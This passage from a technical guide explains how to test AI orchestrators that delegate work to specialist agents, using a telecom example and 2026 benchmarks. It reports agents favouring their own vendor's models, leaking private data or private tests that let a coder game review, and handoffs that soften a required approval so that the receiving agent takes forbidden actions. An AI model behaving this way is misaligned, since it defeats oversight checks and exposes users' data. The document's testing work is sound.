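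Macro-F1 is unstable when a specialist has very few requests. Trace pruning has only three, but it makes up a quarter of the score. If the router leaves one of them unassigned, an otherwise perfect macro-F1 falls by 0.05, compared with less than 0.001 for one schema mapping request. It is best to report each specialist's recall alongside its number of requests, and to write more requests for the rare specialists. Even 20 per specialist is a small sample. The simulation agent's 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 89%.

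### Requests that need several specialists

Both of those tests assume that each request has one correct specialist. The telecom customer needs three, and the orchestrator can make only correct calls and still leave one out. Recall measures the share of required specialists that the orchestrator called. If it calls billing and scheduling but skips technical support, its recall is 2/3. Its precision is still 1 because both calls were needed, so a test that reports only precision would not detect the missing call.

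Kim and colleagues tested an orchestrator's choice of agents on 120 health-checkup questions in Korean. A typical question might be about a blood pressure trend, whether it is worrying and what to change. The questions required 277 agent calls in total. The orchestrator, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify intents, had a recall of 0.989 and a precision of 0.979, which works out to three missing calls and six unneeded ones. It called exactly the right set of agents for 113 of the 120 questions.

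Limiting the same system to one intent per question reduced recall to 0.332. This result is weak evidence about single agents in general, because one call per question could cover at most 120 of the 277. For the same reason, the restricted system is a useful model of an orchestrator that misses many calls.

The share of requests for which the orchestrator calls exactly the right set of specialists is a stricter measure than average recall, and closer to what a customer experiences. If an orchestrator makes each required call 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will make all three calls for the telecom customer only 86% of the time.

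A good way to build these tests is to join requests that the orchestrator already routes correctly on their own. If the orchestrator handles the double charge and the dropping line separately but skips one when they arrive together, the combination caused the missing call to a specialist. The tester can then vary the number of problems and their position, for example by putting one in a subordinate clause after a long complaint about another.

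The test set also needs requests that mention a second specialist's subject without asking that specialist for anything, such as "Thanks for fixing my line yesterday. Why is my bill higher this month?" Here the orchestrator should call only the billing specialist. Kim and colleagues' system has a rule that adds an intent when the question contains a clear cue for it and the model has left it out. Such a rule reduces missing calls but could add unneeded ones. Their 120 questions were a poor test for unneeded calls because only one question needed a single agent.

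### Registries with hundreds of specialists

A larger registry, the list of specialists that the orchestrator can call, contains more plausible wrong choices. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) tested two orchestrators on 208 business scenarios at SAP, using simulated agents and registries of fewer than 10, 20 to 80, or 200 agents. One orchestrator wrote a full plan before making any calls, and the other decided on each step after seeing the last result. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Claude Haiku 4.5 for simpler checks. A model judge measured how much of the expected information reached the final answer.

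| Scenario type | Orchestrator | Fewer than 10 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (1–3 agents needed) | Plans first | 91% | 36% |
| Simple (1–3 agents needed) | Step by step | 96% | 54% |
| Complex (5–10 agents needed) | Plans first | 87% | 73% |
| Complex (5–10 agents needed) | Step by step | 74% | 82% |

Registry size may not have caused the sharp fall on simple scenarios. Dhanyamraju and colleagues warn that each registry size had its own scenarios, and those for 200 agents may have been harder. The complex scenarios also cast doubt on size as the cause, since the step-by-step orchestrator did better on them with 200 agents than with fewer than 10. Partial credit may explain some of the difference between simple and complex scenarios, because missing one agent out of ten loses a small part of the expected answer, while missing the only relevant agent loses all of it.

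A fairer test keeps the requests the same and changes only the registry. Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026), in *SSR*, did this with 250 requests and registries of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 invented agents. Each larger registry included all the agents from the smaller ones, and the right agent was always present. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, read every name and description. It chose correctly every time with 10 or 100 agents, and made six errors each with 500 and 1,000 agents (97.6% correct). Registry size alone therefore did little harm when a request needed one specialist and matched its description exactly. The test doesn't cover vague or outdated descriptions, which are common in real registries.

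The 1,000 agents included 150 *capability twins*, which share another agent's field and speciality but differ in a detail that the request mentions. A telecom tester could add a second billing agent for business accounts and send requests that mention a company account only in passing. Twins test whether the orchestrator uses the details in agents' descriptions, which a registry of unrelated agents wouldn't test.

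At some size, the full list no longer fits. In a separate experiment, Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues used passages from the web in place of agent descriptions. With 5,000 of them, the prompt reached an estimated 448,000 tokens (word fragments), and all 200 calls to the model failed. A search step that passed on at most 20 candidates kept the system working. The accuracy of such a system is a product:

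$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of shortlists with a right agent} \times \text{share of correct choices from those}$$

With the paper's own search method, the shortlist included a right candidate for 95.0% of requests, and the model chose correctly from 93.2% of those shortlists, for an overall accuracy of 88.5%. The shortlist lacked a right candidate 10 times, and the model chose wrongly from a good shortlist 13 times, so a better search engine could have prevented fewer than half of the errors.

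A test should also include at least one simulated specialist that answers confidently outside its field. The simulated agents in the SAP study all refuse such requests, which makes misrouting easy to spot and lets the orchestrator try another agent. A real specialist may answer anyway, as the technical support agent did when it responded to the billing question with general policy.

The SAP study counts each agent once when calculating precision and recall, no matter how often the orchestrator called it, so these metrics measure how well the orchestrator chose agents but can't detect repeated calls.

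### Choosing among models

Sometimes the specialists are general-purpose models that differ mainly in skill and price. *DecisionBench* (May 2026) tests this choice with eleven models from seven vendors. Each model served as orchestrator in turn and could pass subtasks to the other ten. The tasks came from the existing benchmarks GAIA (general research questions), τ-bench (customer service conversations) and BFCL (sequences of function calls). The study included 23,375 task runs across all conditions.

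They first used a fifth of the tasks to measure how often each model succeeded at work involving each of seven skills, such as numerical computation or finding information. On the remaining tasks, a program inferred from the trace which skill the orchestrator was using just before it delegated. The choice counted as correct if it went to the model with the best record on that skill. What varied was the information the orchestrator had about the other models:

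| Information about the other models | Scored delegations | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Profiles from public sources, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Profiles by two judge models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Measured success rates, on demand through a tool | 122 | 29.5% |

A random pick from ten models would be right about 10% of the time, and the orchestrator did barely better when it had only their names. Letting it look up the models' success rates on demand doubled its accuracy. Accuracy rose less when the prompt also included those rates. The researchers suggest that a list in the prompt makes the orchestrator more likely to match on names instead of reading the profiles.

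The percentage of correct choices doubled, but their number fell, from 48 out of 339 with names alone to 36 out of 122 with on-demand profiles. Orchestrators with on-demand profiles delegated much less often, so they may have become better at choosing or may just have dropped their worst delegations. A tester who compares two versions of a router should report the number of calls along with the percentage.

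Several orchestrators favoured models from their own vendor. If a vendor has k of the N models in the pool, its orchestrator would by chance send (k − 1)/(N − 1) of its delegations to the vendor's other models, which is 20% for a vendor with three models out of eleven. GPT-5.5 chose its own vendor's models at 3.65 times the chance rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.85 times, DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 1.53 and Gemini-3-Flash at 1.48. The first two ratios are based on only 52 and 27 delegations. Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose other Google models at only 0.70 times the chance rate.

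A high ratio doesn't prove bias, because the vendor's other models might be the best ones for the work. To check for bias, the tester can swap the names shown for two specialists, keep their models, instructions and tools the same, and repeat the requests. If the same name still gets the work, the orchestrator is choosing by name. Repeating the requests with neutral labels, such as A and B, then shows how it chooses without brand names.

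*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that model labels affect which specialist an orchestrator chooses. Across eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, a specialist from the orchestrator's own model family received a share of tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split. When the researchers swapped the displayed model names, the share of tasks in which one designated specialist received work rose from 64.2% to 79.1%. In the examples the paper describes, however, the set of models behind the labels changed along with the label, so a cleaner test would change only the label.

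Reputation can have the same effect as kinship. In *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (2025), an orchestrator called JARVIS picked the same one of five image-captioning models for every prompt in a dataset. The descriptions included each model's online "likes", and JARVIS usually favoured the model with the most. Without those numbers, it relied on its prior knowledge of the model names. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B sent 73% of 300 difficult exam questions to GPT-5 despite an instruction to keep costs low. Removing popularity figures from the descriptions, or swapping them between specialists, is a simple addition to the label test.

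### When better choices don't improve the answers

DecisionBench's on-demand profiles doubled the rate of correct choices, but average success hardly changed, going from 40.7% to 40.8% on GAIA, from 69.5% to 69.4% on τ-bench and from 53.6% to 53.9% on BFCL.

The main reason is probably that the orchestrators rarely delegated. With names only, they made 0.41 calls per task on GAIA, 0.17 on BFCL and 0.02 on τ-bench, and with on-demand profiles they made even fewer. The possible gain is roughly the number of calls per task, times the increase in the share of correct choices, times how much more often the best model succeeds than the one it replaces. On GAIA with on-demand profiles, the orchestrators made 0.19 calls per task, and the share of correct choices rose by about 0.15. If the best model succeeds 20 percentage points more often, the gain is about 0.6 of a percentage point, too small to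 detect reliably in a test of this size. The difference between the models may well be less than 20 points, because the scoring treats the second-best model as just as wrong as the worst.

The averages also hide differences between orchestrators. On GAIA, on-demand profiles raised Gemini-3-Flash's success rate from 40.6% to 57.1% and its share of correct first choices from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 4.5 points with the same profiles. Each combination ran only once, so some of this variation may be chance.

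The researchers estimate that perfect single-step delegation would raise success by 15 points on τ-bench, 27 on GAIA and 31 on BFCL. The estimate assumes that the orchestrator hands each whole task to the model with the best record on the task's main skill, and that this model succeeds as often as it did in the first fifth of the tasks. This is an optimistic upper limit, because some of those success rates come from a few dozen tasks or fewer, and picking the highest of several noisy rates tends to overstate how good the winner is. Much of the gain would come from a strong model replacing a weak one, so a company could get part of it by choosing a better orchestrator model. On GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 could rise from 17% to 80% by handing everything over, while Gemini-3.1-Pro, already at 93%, had almost nothing to gain.

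In the health-checkup system, the choice of agents mattered a great deal, but averaging scores across criteria diluted the effect. Going from one agent per question to the full set raised recall from 0.332 to 0.989, while the main judge's average score rose only from 1.695 to 1.797 out of 2. Six of the seven criteria cover qualities such as numerical accuracy and medical safety, and a reply that answers only one question out of three can still do well on those. The score for covering every part of the question rose by 0.192, almost twice as much as the average. Two human evaluators preferred the answers from the full set in about two-thirds of comparisons, though those answers were also a third longer. For requests with several parts, a tester should report coverage as a separate score.

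A loose definition of success can hide misrouting. Acharya and colleagues counted a task as successful if the system returned a reply within ten minutes that was neither empty nor a refusal. By that standard it succeeded in 117 of 120 cases, but it chose the right agent in only 108. At least nine requests therefore counted as successes after going to the wrong agent or to none. When one of the study's four expert users hit a routing failure, selecting the hypothesis agent by hand produced the desired result. Testers can likewise send any failed request straight to the specialist in the reference plan. If the answer is good, the specialist can do the work, and the fault lies in the choice of specialist or in the delegation message.

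## Testing what each specialist is told: leaked and missing information

A specialist with a fresh context gets most of its information about the customer's case from the delegation message. If the right specialist returns a wrong or incomplete answer, the tester should read that message before blaming the specialist. To judge the message, the tester needs a written standard for what it had to include and leave out.

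### Writing down who needs what

To apply the need-only rule, a tester lists the separate facts and instructions that the orchestrator has, then marks which specialists need each one. For the telecom customer, the list might look like this:

| Information | Billing | Technical support | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
| Two charges of £42 on 3 March, card ending 4417 | Needs it | | |
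| Refund a duplicate once | Needs it | | |
| Connection drops every evening since Monday | | Needs it | |
| Customer has restarted the router twice | | Needs it | |
| Friday, after 1 p.m. | | | Needs it |
| Engineer must replace the outside cable | | | Needs it |
| Full card number | | | |

No specialist needs the full card number, because billing can find the payment from the last four digits. The other marks depend on how the company defines each job. If scheduling also texts the customer to explain the visit, it may need the detail about the dropped connection too, so the tester should settle the job descriptions first.

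Any needed item that a message omits is missing context, and any item it includes from an empty cell is a leak. An orchestrator can avoid missing context by pasting everything into every message, or avoid leaks by sending almost nothing. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared these extremes on 50 questions from GAIA. Specialists that received only an instruction lacked details from earlier steps, while those that inherited the whole context also received a lot of irrelevant material. Letting the orchestrator select the relevant history scored best.

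### Why leakage matters

Some leaks defeat the purpose of having separate specialists. For example, one agent might write code and another review it using private tests. If the orchestrator copies those tests into the coder's message, the coder can write code that passes them without solving the problem, so the reviewer's approval is no longer evidence that the code works.

Personal data also raises a legal problem. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, separate three levels of harm: a message contains more personal data than the task requires, the extra copy makes a later exposure more likely, and an unauthorised person sees the data. Their benchmark measures the first. They argue that even if the data never leaves the company, this level alone may break data protection rules such as the European Union's GDPR, which limits the use of personal data to what is necessary.

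Irrelevant text can also change a specialist's judgement. The evidence for this comes from a single agent whose instructions consist of several modules, not from messages between agents. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, tested a job evaluation agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores from 1 to 5 how well a candidate's CV matches a job. They left the scoring module alone and changed the text around it in three ways:

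- They added an unrelated 200-line module for evaluating recipes.
- They added a "Professional Chef" job type to a shared rules file, although none of the jobs involved cooking.
- They changed headings, markers and the order of sections without changing the meaning.

The experiment ran four conditions, including the unmodified version, three times on each of 12 job descriptions, for a total of 144 trials. No recommendation changed, and only the chef entry had a detectable effect on scores. It raised the average score by 0.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31), which is 0.63 times the standard deviation of the shifts across jobs (Cohen's d).

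This is modest evidence, since the interval barely excludes zero and rests on 12 jobs, but the method is easy to reuse. A tester who finds a leaked sentence in a delegation message can send the specialist that message several times with the sentence and several times without it, then compare the results. If the billing specialist issues the same refund either way, the leak isn't causing billing errors, though it may still be a privacy problem.

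### How PerspectiveGap tests the messages

PerspectiveGap applies the need-only rule to 110 scenarios from software engineering, medicine, law and other fields. The test of one scenario goes as follows:

1. The model reads a description of the project and a list of two to six specialists, which the benchmark calls roles.
2. It also receives 7 to 13 fragments of information in shuffled order. One is a distractor, such as advice on naming the tags in a prompt. That advice may help the model while it is writing, but no specialist has any use for it.
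3. In the assignment task, the model lists the fragments each role should receive.
4. In a separate writing task, it writes the actual prompt for each role from the same fragments.
5. A program compares both results with an answer key.

In one scenario, five agents work on mathematical optimisation problems. A theorist and a coder each write a file, each has a reviewer, and a dispatcher decides whose turn it is. The dispatcher needs only one of the 12 listed fragments, the rule for taking turns. Another fragment tells the agents to end each turn with a short report. The dispatcher doesn't need that fragment because it reads the reports but doesn't write any. The theorist needs the rule for writing the theory but not the rule for reviewing it, which is for the reviewer.

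Scoring the assignment task only requires comparing two lists. For the writing task, the program has to recognise a fragment inside a longer prompt. It builds a "fingerprint" for each fragment from the words and two- or three-word phrases that distinguish it from the other fragments in the scenario. A prompt must contain at least 0.7 of the fingerprint of every fragment its role needs, and less than 0.3 of the fingerprint of any other fragment. A half-copied fragment therefore counts as missing if the role needed it and as leaked if it didn't.

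Fingerprints are useful when two fragments share most of their words. For example, "Write the plan to PLAN.md" and "Write the solution to SOLUTION.md" differ only in a few important words. The program matched human labels on 712 of 716 examples. This shows that it can detect whether a fragment is in a prompt, but it doesn't show that the answer key is right about which specialists need it.

### Calculating the scores

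Each score counts pairs of one role and one fragment. Coverage is the benchmark's name for recall, here the share of needed pairs that the model included, and precision works as it does for specialist calls. The benchmark adds a net score, in which TP is the number of needed pairs that the model included, FN the number it omitted and FP the number of extra pairs it added:

$$\text{net score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{TP-FP-FN}{TP+FN}\right)$$

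A response gets a strict pass only if FP and FN are both zero. The benchmark's main result is the share of responses that pass.

The telecom table has nine needed pairs. Suppose the orchestrator doesn't tell scheduling about the cable and gives the full card number to both technical support and scheduling. It has included eight needed pairs, omitted one and leaked two. Coverage is 8/9, or 0.89, and precision is 8/10, or 0.80. The net score is (8 − 2 − 1)/9 = 5/9, or 0.56, and the response fails the strict test.

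If the orchestrator instead pasted all eight rows into all three messages, coverage would be 1, but 15 of the 24 pairs would be leaks, so precision would drop to 0.38 and the net score to zero. An orchestrator can maximize coverage by sending everything or avoid all leaks by sending nothing, so neither measure is enough on its own.

These formulas give every pair the same weight, so telling technical support that the customer is free on Friday counts as much as telling it the card number. A company may prefer three labels: needed, allowed and forbidden. A harmless extra then carries no penalty, and a single forbidden item fails the run.

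### Results for 33 models

The average pass rate across both tasks was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 came first with 62.0%, well ahead of GPT-5.6-Terra with 42.7%. The table shows eight of the 33 models, with coverage and precision for the writing task:

| Model | Pass, assignment | Pass, writing | Coverage, writing | Precision, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.4% | 45.0% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
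| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 95.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 63.9% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.0% | 16.4% | 57.6% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 95.6% | 84.0% |

The pass rates are low partly because one mistake fails the whole response. The published ratios imply about 13 needed pairs per scenario on average, so even a model that never leaked and had a 95% chance of including each pair would pass only about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 10.0% of the writing tasks, but its coverage and precision were both above 93%, so most of its prompts were probably close to correct.

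Models with similar pass rates can also have opposite faults. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely leaked information in the writing task, but its prompts lacked more than 40% of what the roles needed. GPT-5.4 passed on nearly everything the roles needed, but it also added a lot that didn't belong, including the distractor about 1.7 times per scenario. An instruction to pass on more context might help Claude Sonnet 5 and would probably make GPT-5.4 worse.

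Claude Sonnet 5 had a coverage of 94.4% when it only had to assign fragments, so it could usually identify which role needed which information. When its written prompts failed, it had either left the information out or reworded it so freely that the fingerprints no longer matched. A person would have to read some of the failed prompts to find out which. GPT-5.6-Sol assigned the distractor to a role about once per scenario, but put it into a written prompt only a quarter as often. Because results on the two tasks can differ this much, a tester should score the messages an orchestrator writes, not its answers to questions about who needs what.

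The benchmark's average leakage figure, 217.9%, is a count written as a percentage, equal to about 2.2 leaked pairs per scenario in the assignment task. A fragment that reaches three wrong roles counts as three pairs. Weak models raise the average considerably. GPT-5.4-nano's coverage and precision imply that it leaked roughly 20 pairs per scenario, while the best model from each of the ten companies leaked between 0.2 and 1.7.

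The kind of leak matters as well. GPT-5.5 leaked 0.49 pairs per scenario and Claude Fable 5 leaked 0.40, but nearly all of Claude Fable 5's leaks were the distractor, which is clutter, while nearly all of GPT-5.5's were fragments meant for another role. Private tests would reach a coder through the second kind of leak, so a company that uses specialists to keep information apart should count the two kinds separately.

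### Common mistakes

Models often left out background that several roles needed. In the assignment task, they failed to give the shared problem description to between 12.1% and 38.7% of the roles that produce work, depending on how the scenario arranged its roles, and to between 17.3% and 44.9% of the reviewers. These figures cover 27 of the 33 models. In the telecom example, the shared background is the account number, which all three specialists need. The orchestrator may pass on the details specific to each job but omit that number.

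The models also confused which agents owned which file. In scenarios where one pair of agents writes a plan and another pair writes the solution, they sent each of the two handoff instructions to a wrong role in about a quarter of the possible cases, again across 27 models. An agent that receives the other pair's instruction may overwrite that pair's file.

A third mistake is to put an instruction where the specialist can't see it in time. For example, a model may write "read this file first" inside the file itself, or the telecom orchestrator might put a note to the engineer in the customer's billing record, which the engineer never opens. A program that searches all the orchestrator's output for the right text would miss this error, so the test has to check each specialist's message separately.

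Sun and colleagues also found that more distractors led to more leaks, with six models averaging 1.2 leaked pairs per scenario with three distractors. Asking three small models to list privately what each role needed before writing didn't raise their pass rates. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% of a 30-scenario subset at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort. The difference is three scenarios, too few to show that medium effort is best, but it is a good reason to test with the setting the company will use.

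### How far to trust the benchmark

PerspectiveGap uses answer keys written and checked by the same five people who created it. Nobody outside the team has measured how often independent experts would agree with the keys, and some decisions are debatable. In the optimisation scenario, the key requires the orchestrator to give the theorist's list of mathematical tools to the theorist's reviewer too, on the grounds that the reviewer needs it to judge the analysis. A reasonable orchestrator might leave the list out and would then fail the strict test.

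The researchers acknowledge that the scorer penalises paraphrase. In real use, a good delegation message often should reword the material, since a specialist may need only two sentences from a long complaint. The fingerprint method is therefore safest for text that has to arrive unchanged, such as file names, account numbers and fixed rules.

The test is also easier than real orchestration in one respect, because the model receives all the information as a short list of separate fragments. The telecom orchestrator has to find the relevant facts in a conversation, and the cable comes up only halfway through the run. A tester can cover this by cutting off real traces just before a delegation and scoring the model's next message. EvalScope's *PerspectiveGap Prompt Writing*, a guide for a model-testing toolkit, explains how to run both tasks with the original scorer. The toolkit also accepts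 a local data file in the same format, so a company can add its own scenarios.

PerspectiveGap never runs the specialists, so it doesn't measure how often a bad message spoils the work. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on missing context in *AppSci-Bench*. They asked seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, to build AI agents for business tasks. In their own system, an orchestrator plans the work and a specialist writes the code using only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields were lost between the two, and code with the wrong names can't exchange data with the rest of the system.

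This happened mostly with weaker models and did not hurt the strongest. In runs where the models didn't have to test and improve their own work, Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% in this divided system and 51.7% in Claude Code, its vendor's coding tool. The benchmark uses the worst of three builds for each test item, so its score is sensitive to occasional failures. Exact names are also among the easiest things to check, since a program can search the delegation message for each one.

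### Finding personal data in messages

Each of AgentLeak's 1,000 scenarios has a store of private fields (median 29) and a list of the fields that the task requires (median 3). Two domain experts, such as health compliance officers or lawyers, rated every private field, and a field went on the list only if both considered it at least probably necessary. Testers can copy this procedure, which is sounder than having one developer decide.

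The experiments used a coordinator and one worker, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large or Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are old models by now. Half of the scenarios involved no attack, only an ordinary task. In 2,485 such runs, these shares leaked at least one private field:

| Where the data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 69.3% |
| Shared memory | 46.4% |
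| Final output | 26.6% |

Runs with simulated attacks had similar rates, so attackers were not the main cause. Across all runs, with and without attacks, 41.7% had a clean final output but a leak somewhere inside the system. A test that reads only the final output would therefore miss about three-fifths of the runs that leaked anything. The abstract describes the 41.7% as the share of violations that output checks miss, but it is a share of all runs.

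The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. A run counts as leaking if it exposes even one of the fields off the list, about 26 in a typical scenario, so the 69.3% rate doesn't measure how much data leaked. The definitions also conflict, because the formal one exempts fields that the task needs, while another treats every private field in an internal message as unauthorised. In a smaller attack-free test of four agent frameworks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked in messages between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but the attack-free runs in that experiment leaked just as often as the rest. The difference probably comes from the set-up, so a company should measure its own system instead of relying on either figure.

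Detection is the hardest part of such a test, because models paraphrase. A message may contain "the patient is being treated for diabetes" instead of the diagnosis code. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 labelled passages:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for planted marker strings | 1.000 | 0.080 |
| Markers plus patterns, such as card number formats | 0.989 | 0.180 |
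| Model judge alone | 0.941 | 0.926 |
| All three | 0.952 | 0.934 |

Text searches almost never raised a false alarm but missed more than four-fifths of the leaks. They are still useful for information with a fixed format, such as a full card number, which a pattern can catch in the telecom orchestrator's messages without a judge. Finding the customer's plans for Friday would take a judge or a person, because they have no fixed format.

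Blocking leaks can also remove context that a specialist needs. The researchers built a filter that masked disallowed fields in internal messages and tested it on 120 scenarios, some with attacks. The share of scenarios with internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data. Tests of such a filter should therefore measure coverage and task success as well as leaks.

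### Following planted markers

Marker strings miss paraphrases, but they are cheap and give the same result every time. They can also show where a piece of information went. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollabBench*, use them to measure leaks from one task to the next. They plant private strings in task A, run task B in the same session, and search its output:

$$\text{cross-task leakage} = \frac{\text{private strings from task A found in task B's output}}{\text{all private strings planted in task A}}$$

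Strings the agents had permission to share don't count as leaks. On 228 tasks, leakage averaged 2.6% for GPT-4.1 mini, 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 4.7% for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B and 4.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are small models, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Leakage varied more with how the agents were arranged. It was between 0% and 0.4% when they worked in a simple chain, and between 6.2% and 11.5% when one agent's output branched out to several others.

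At the telecom company, this kind of leak would reveal one customer's account number while the orchestrator was helping another customer. This differs from leakage between specialists, but the same method can test for both. The tester adds a unique invented string to each specialist's private information, then searches every other specialist's messages for it. A low score rules out only exact copying, because the search misses paraphrases.

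Markers can also detect missing context. In another of the benchmark's tests, the first agent receives a string that should reach the last one. The score is the deepest point the string reaches, divided by the full depth of the arrangement. When several branches met in one agent, the four models' average scores ranged from 20.7% to 81.7%, compared with 48.3% to 97.4% in a simple chain. Mazumder and colleagues found that an agent combining several inputs tended to drop details that appeared in only one of them. An orchestrator also combines inputs whenever several specialists report back. In the telecom example, only technical support's report mentions the cable, so a tester can put an invented part number in that report and check whether it reaches scheduling.

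Specialists also need to report failures to the orchestrator. In one web search that Stojanovska and colleagues describe, the orchestrator requested figures from the World Bank's website, but the site's rules prevented the specialist from opening the page. Unless the specialist reports this, the orchestrator can't detect that the answer came from another source. A tester can make one source unavailable and check whether the specialist's final message mentions it.

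### Conditions that turn into suggestions

A message can contain every required fact and still mislead the specialist. An orchestrator could rewrite "Check whether one charge is a duplicate. If so, refund it" as "Refund the second charge. We usually check for duplicates, but that's a formality". A search for the word "duplicate" would match both versions, and a fingerprint might too.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In each of their test cases, a reviewing agent had correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. A second step wrote a handoff message, and another agent chose an action based on that message without seeing the original policy. Across 1,296 runs with six model configurations, this last agent never took a forbidden action when the message stated the condition in full. When messages put off responsibility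 for the approval, 76.7% of them no longer treated the condition as binding, and the agent took a forbidden action in 60.8% of runs.

The researchers deliberately produced weakened messages, so these rates don't show how often an orchestrator would write one unprompted. The receiving agent also had instructions not to stop for a mere caveat, which must have raised the number of forbidden actions. The study does show that the wording caused the actions. The researchers took 64 handoff messages, most of them damaged, and ran each through two versions of the receiving agent. With the messages unchanged, it chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. After they restored the full description of the condition, it did so in none.

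The full description had four parts: an explicit instruction to stop, what must happen first, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Without the instruction to stop, the agent chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of runs. When any one of the other three parts was left out instead, it never did. For a delegation message to billing, a tester could require "Do not refund until you have confirmed a duplicate" and fail any version that turns this into background information.

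The tester has to check the message even if the specialist behaves correctly. When Sun, Wang and colleagues left the damaged messages unchanged but told the receiving agent to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell to 1.6%. Another specialist without that instruction could still have acted on the same messages.

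## Detecting requests that are reworded, bundled or sent again

Rewording a request can change what a specialist looks for as well as what it is allowed to do. Stojanovska and colleagues gave an orchestrator running on GPT-5 a list of titles and asked for their release years. One was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but the orchestrator sent its specialist a request about the Lord Huron song of that name. The specialist returned 2015, the correct year for the song, so the user got the wrong year for the novel.

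A misdirected search can also lead to repeated calls. If a specialist has the wrong target or can't open a source, and its final message doesn't mention this, the orchestrator may ask again and the next specialist will have the same problem, as happened with the blocked World Bank page. Bundled requests add to the problem because a specialist with five questions can get more wrong and leave more out.

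### Delegation compared with direct search

Stojanovska and colleagues tested four set-ups:

- A model with no tools answers from memory.
- A single agent searches the web itself.
- Under forced delegation, an orchestrator must split the request and send each part to a specialist that can search the web.
- Under optional delegation, the orchestrator may answer some parts from memory and delegate the rest.

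The orchestrator can't search in either delegated set-up, and it runs on the same model as its specialists. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all more than a year old by December 2026.

The requests came from four datasets. They asked for the release years of five books, the ages at which people won a particular Nobel Prize, the economic growth of four countries, or the launch years of four products. Half of each comparison used facts from 2014 to 2021, which the models could have seen in training. The other half used facts from 2025 and 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. The average accuracy was:

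| Set-up | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Delegation did little harm when the orchestrator might already know the answer, but much more when it couldn't. GPT-5 had the largest drop, scoring 0.89 on growth figures for 2025 as a single agent, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. Qwen3-30B was an exception, since forced delegation helped it in six of eight combinations of dataset and period. The sets of recent facts have only 12 to 30 requests each, so a small difference for one model on one dataset means little.

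Search limits may explain part of the gap. A single agent with five books could make ten searches and use six of them on one obscure title. A specialist could make only two searches per call, so a title that needed more required a second call. Anyone repeating this comparison should allow both set-ups the same number of searches per item.

### Additions that change the question

The book requests listed titles without calling them books. An orchestrator that receives five titles together can infer what they have in common, but a specialist that receives only one can't. It therefore makes sense for the orchestrator to add "the novel" to the message if it recognizes the title.

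GPT-5 added the type of work to up to 98% of its messages about older books. Under forced delegation, 93% of these additions were correct for older books, but only 6% were correct for books from 2026. When GPT-5 worked as a single agent, its first searches were also less reliable for recent books, with 63% of such additions correct. Wrong guesses do less damage in that setup because the agent that guessed also sees the search results and can correct itself. A specialist can't tell that a type such as "song" was a guess. For *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked for a film. The novel appeared three times in the specialist's results, but the specialist still answered 1913, and the orchestrator passed that answer on.

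But naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring* helped one specialist find the right book, so banning additions would be a mistake. A tester can instead check additions in two steps. First, a model judge compares the delegation message with the original request and copies out any words that narrow or change the request's meaning. Stojanovska and colleagues told their judge to look for a type of work, a person, a description, a date, a rule for choosing between candidates, a named source or an altered title. The judge did not assess whether the additions were true. In the second step, a person or program checks each addition against the conversation and the company's records.

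In the telecom example, the customer says the connection keeps dropping. If the orchestrator writes "the customer has a weak wifi signal upstairs", the judge should copy out "weak wifi signal upstairs", and the tester will find nothing in the conversation to support it. Without this check, technical support might spend the call on the wifi and never test the line.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DynaFlow*, use a narrower rubric to select training examples for an orchestrator that writes its plans as short programs. A judge model reads the question and the program, without the correct answer or the results, and looks for three kinds of defect:

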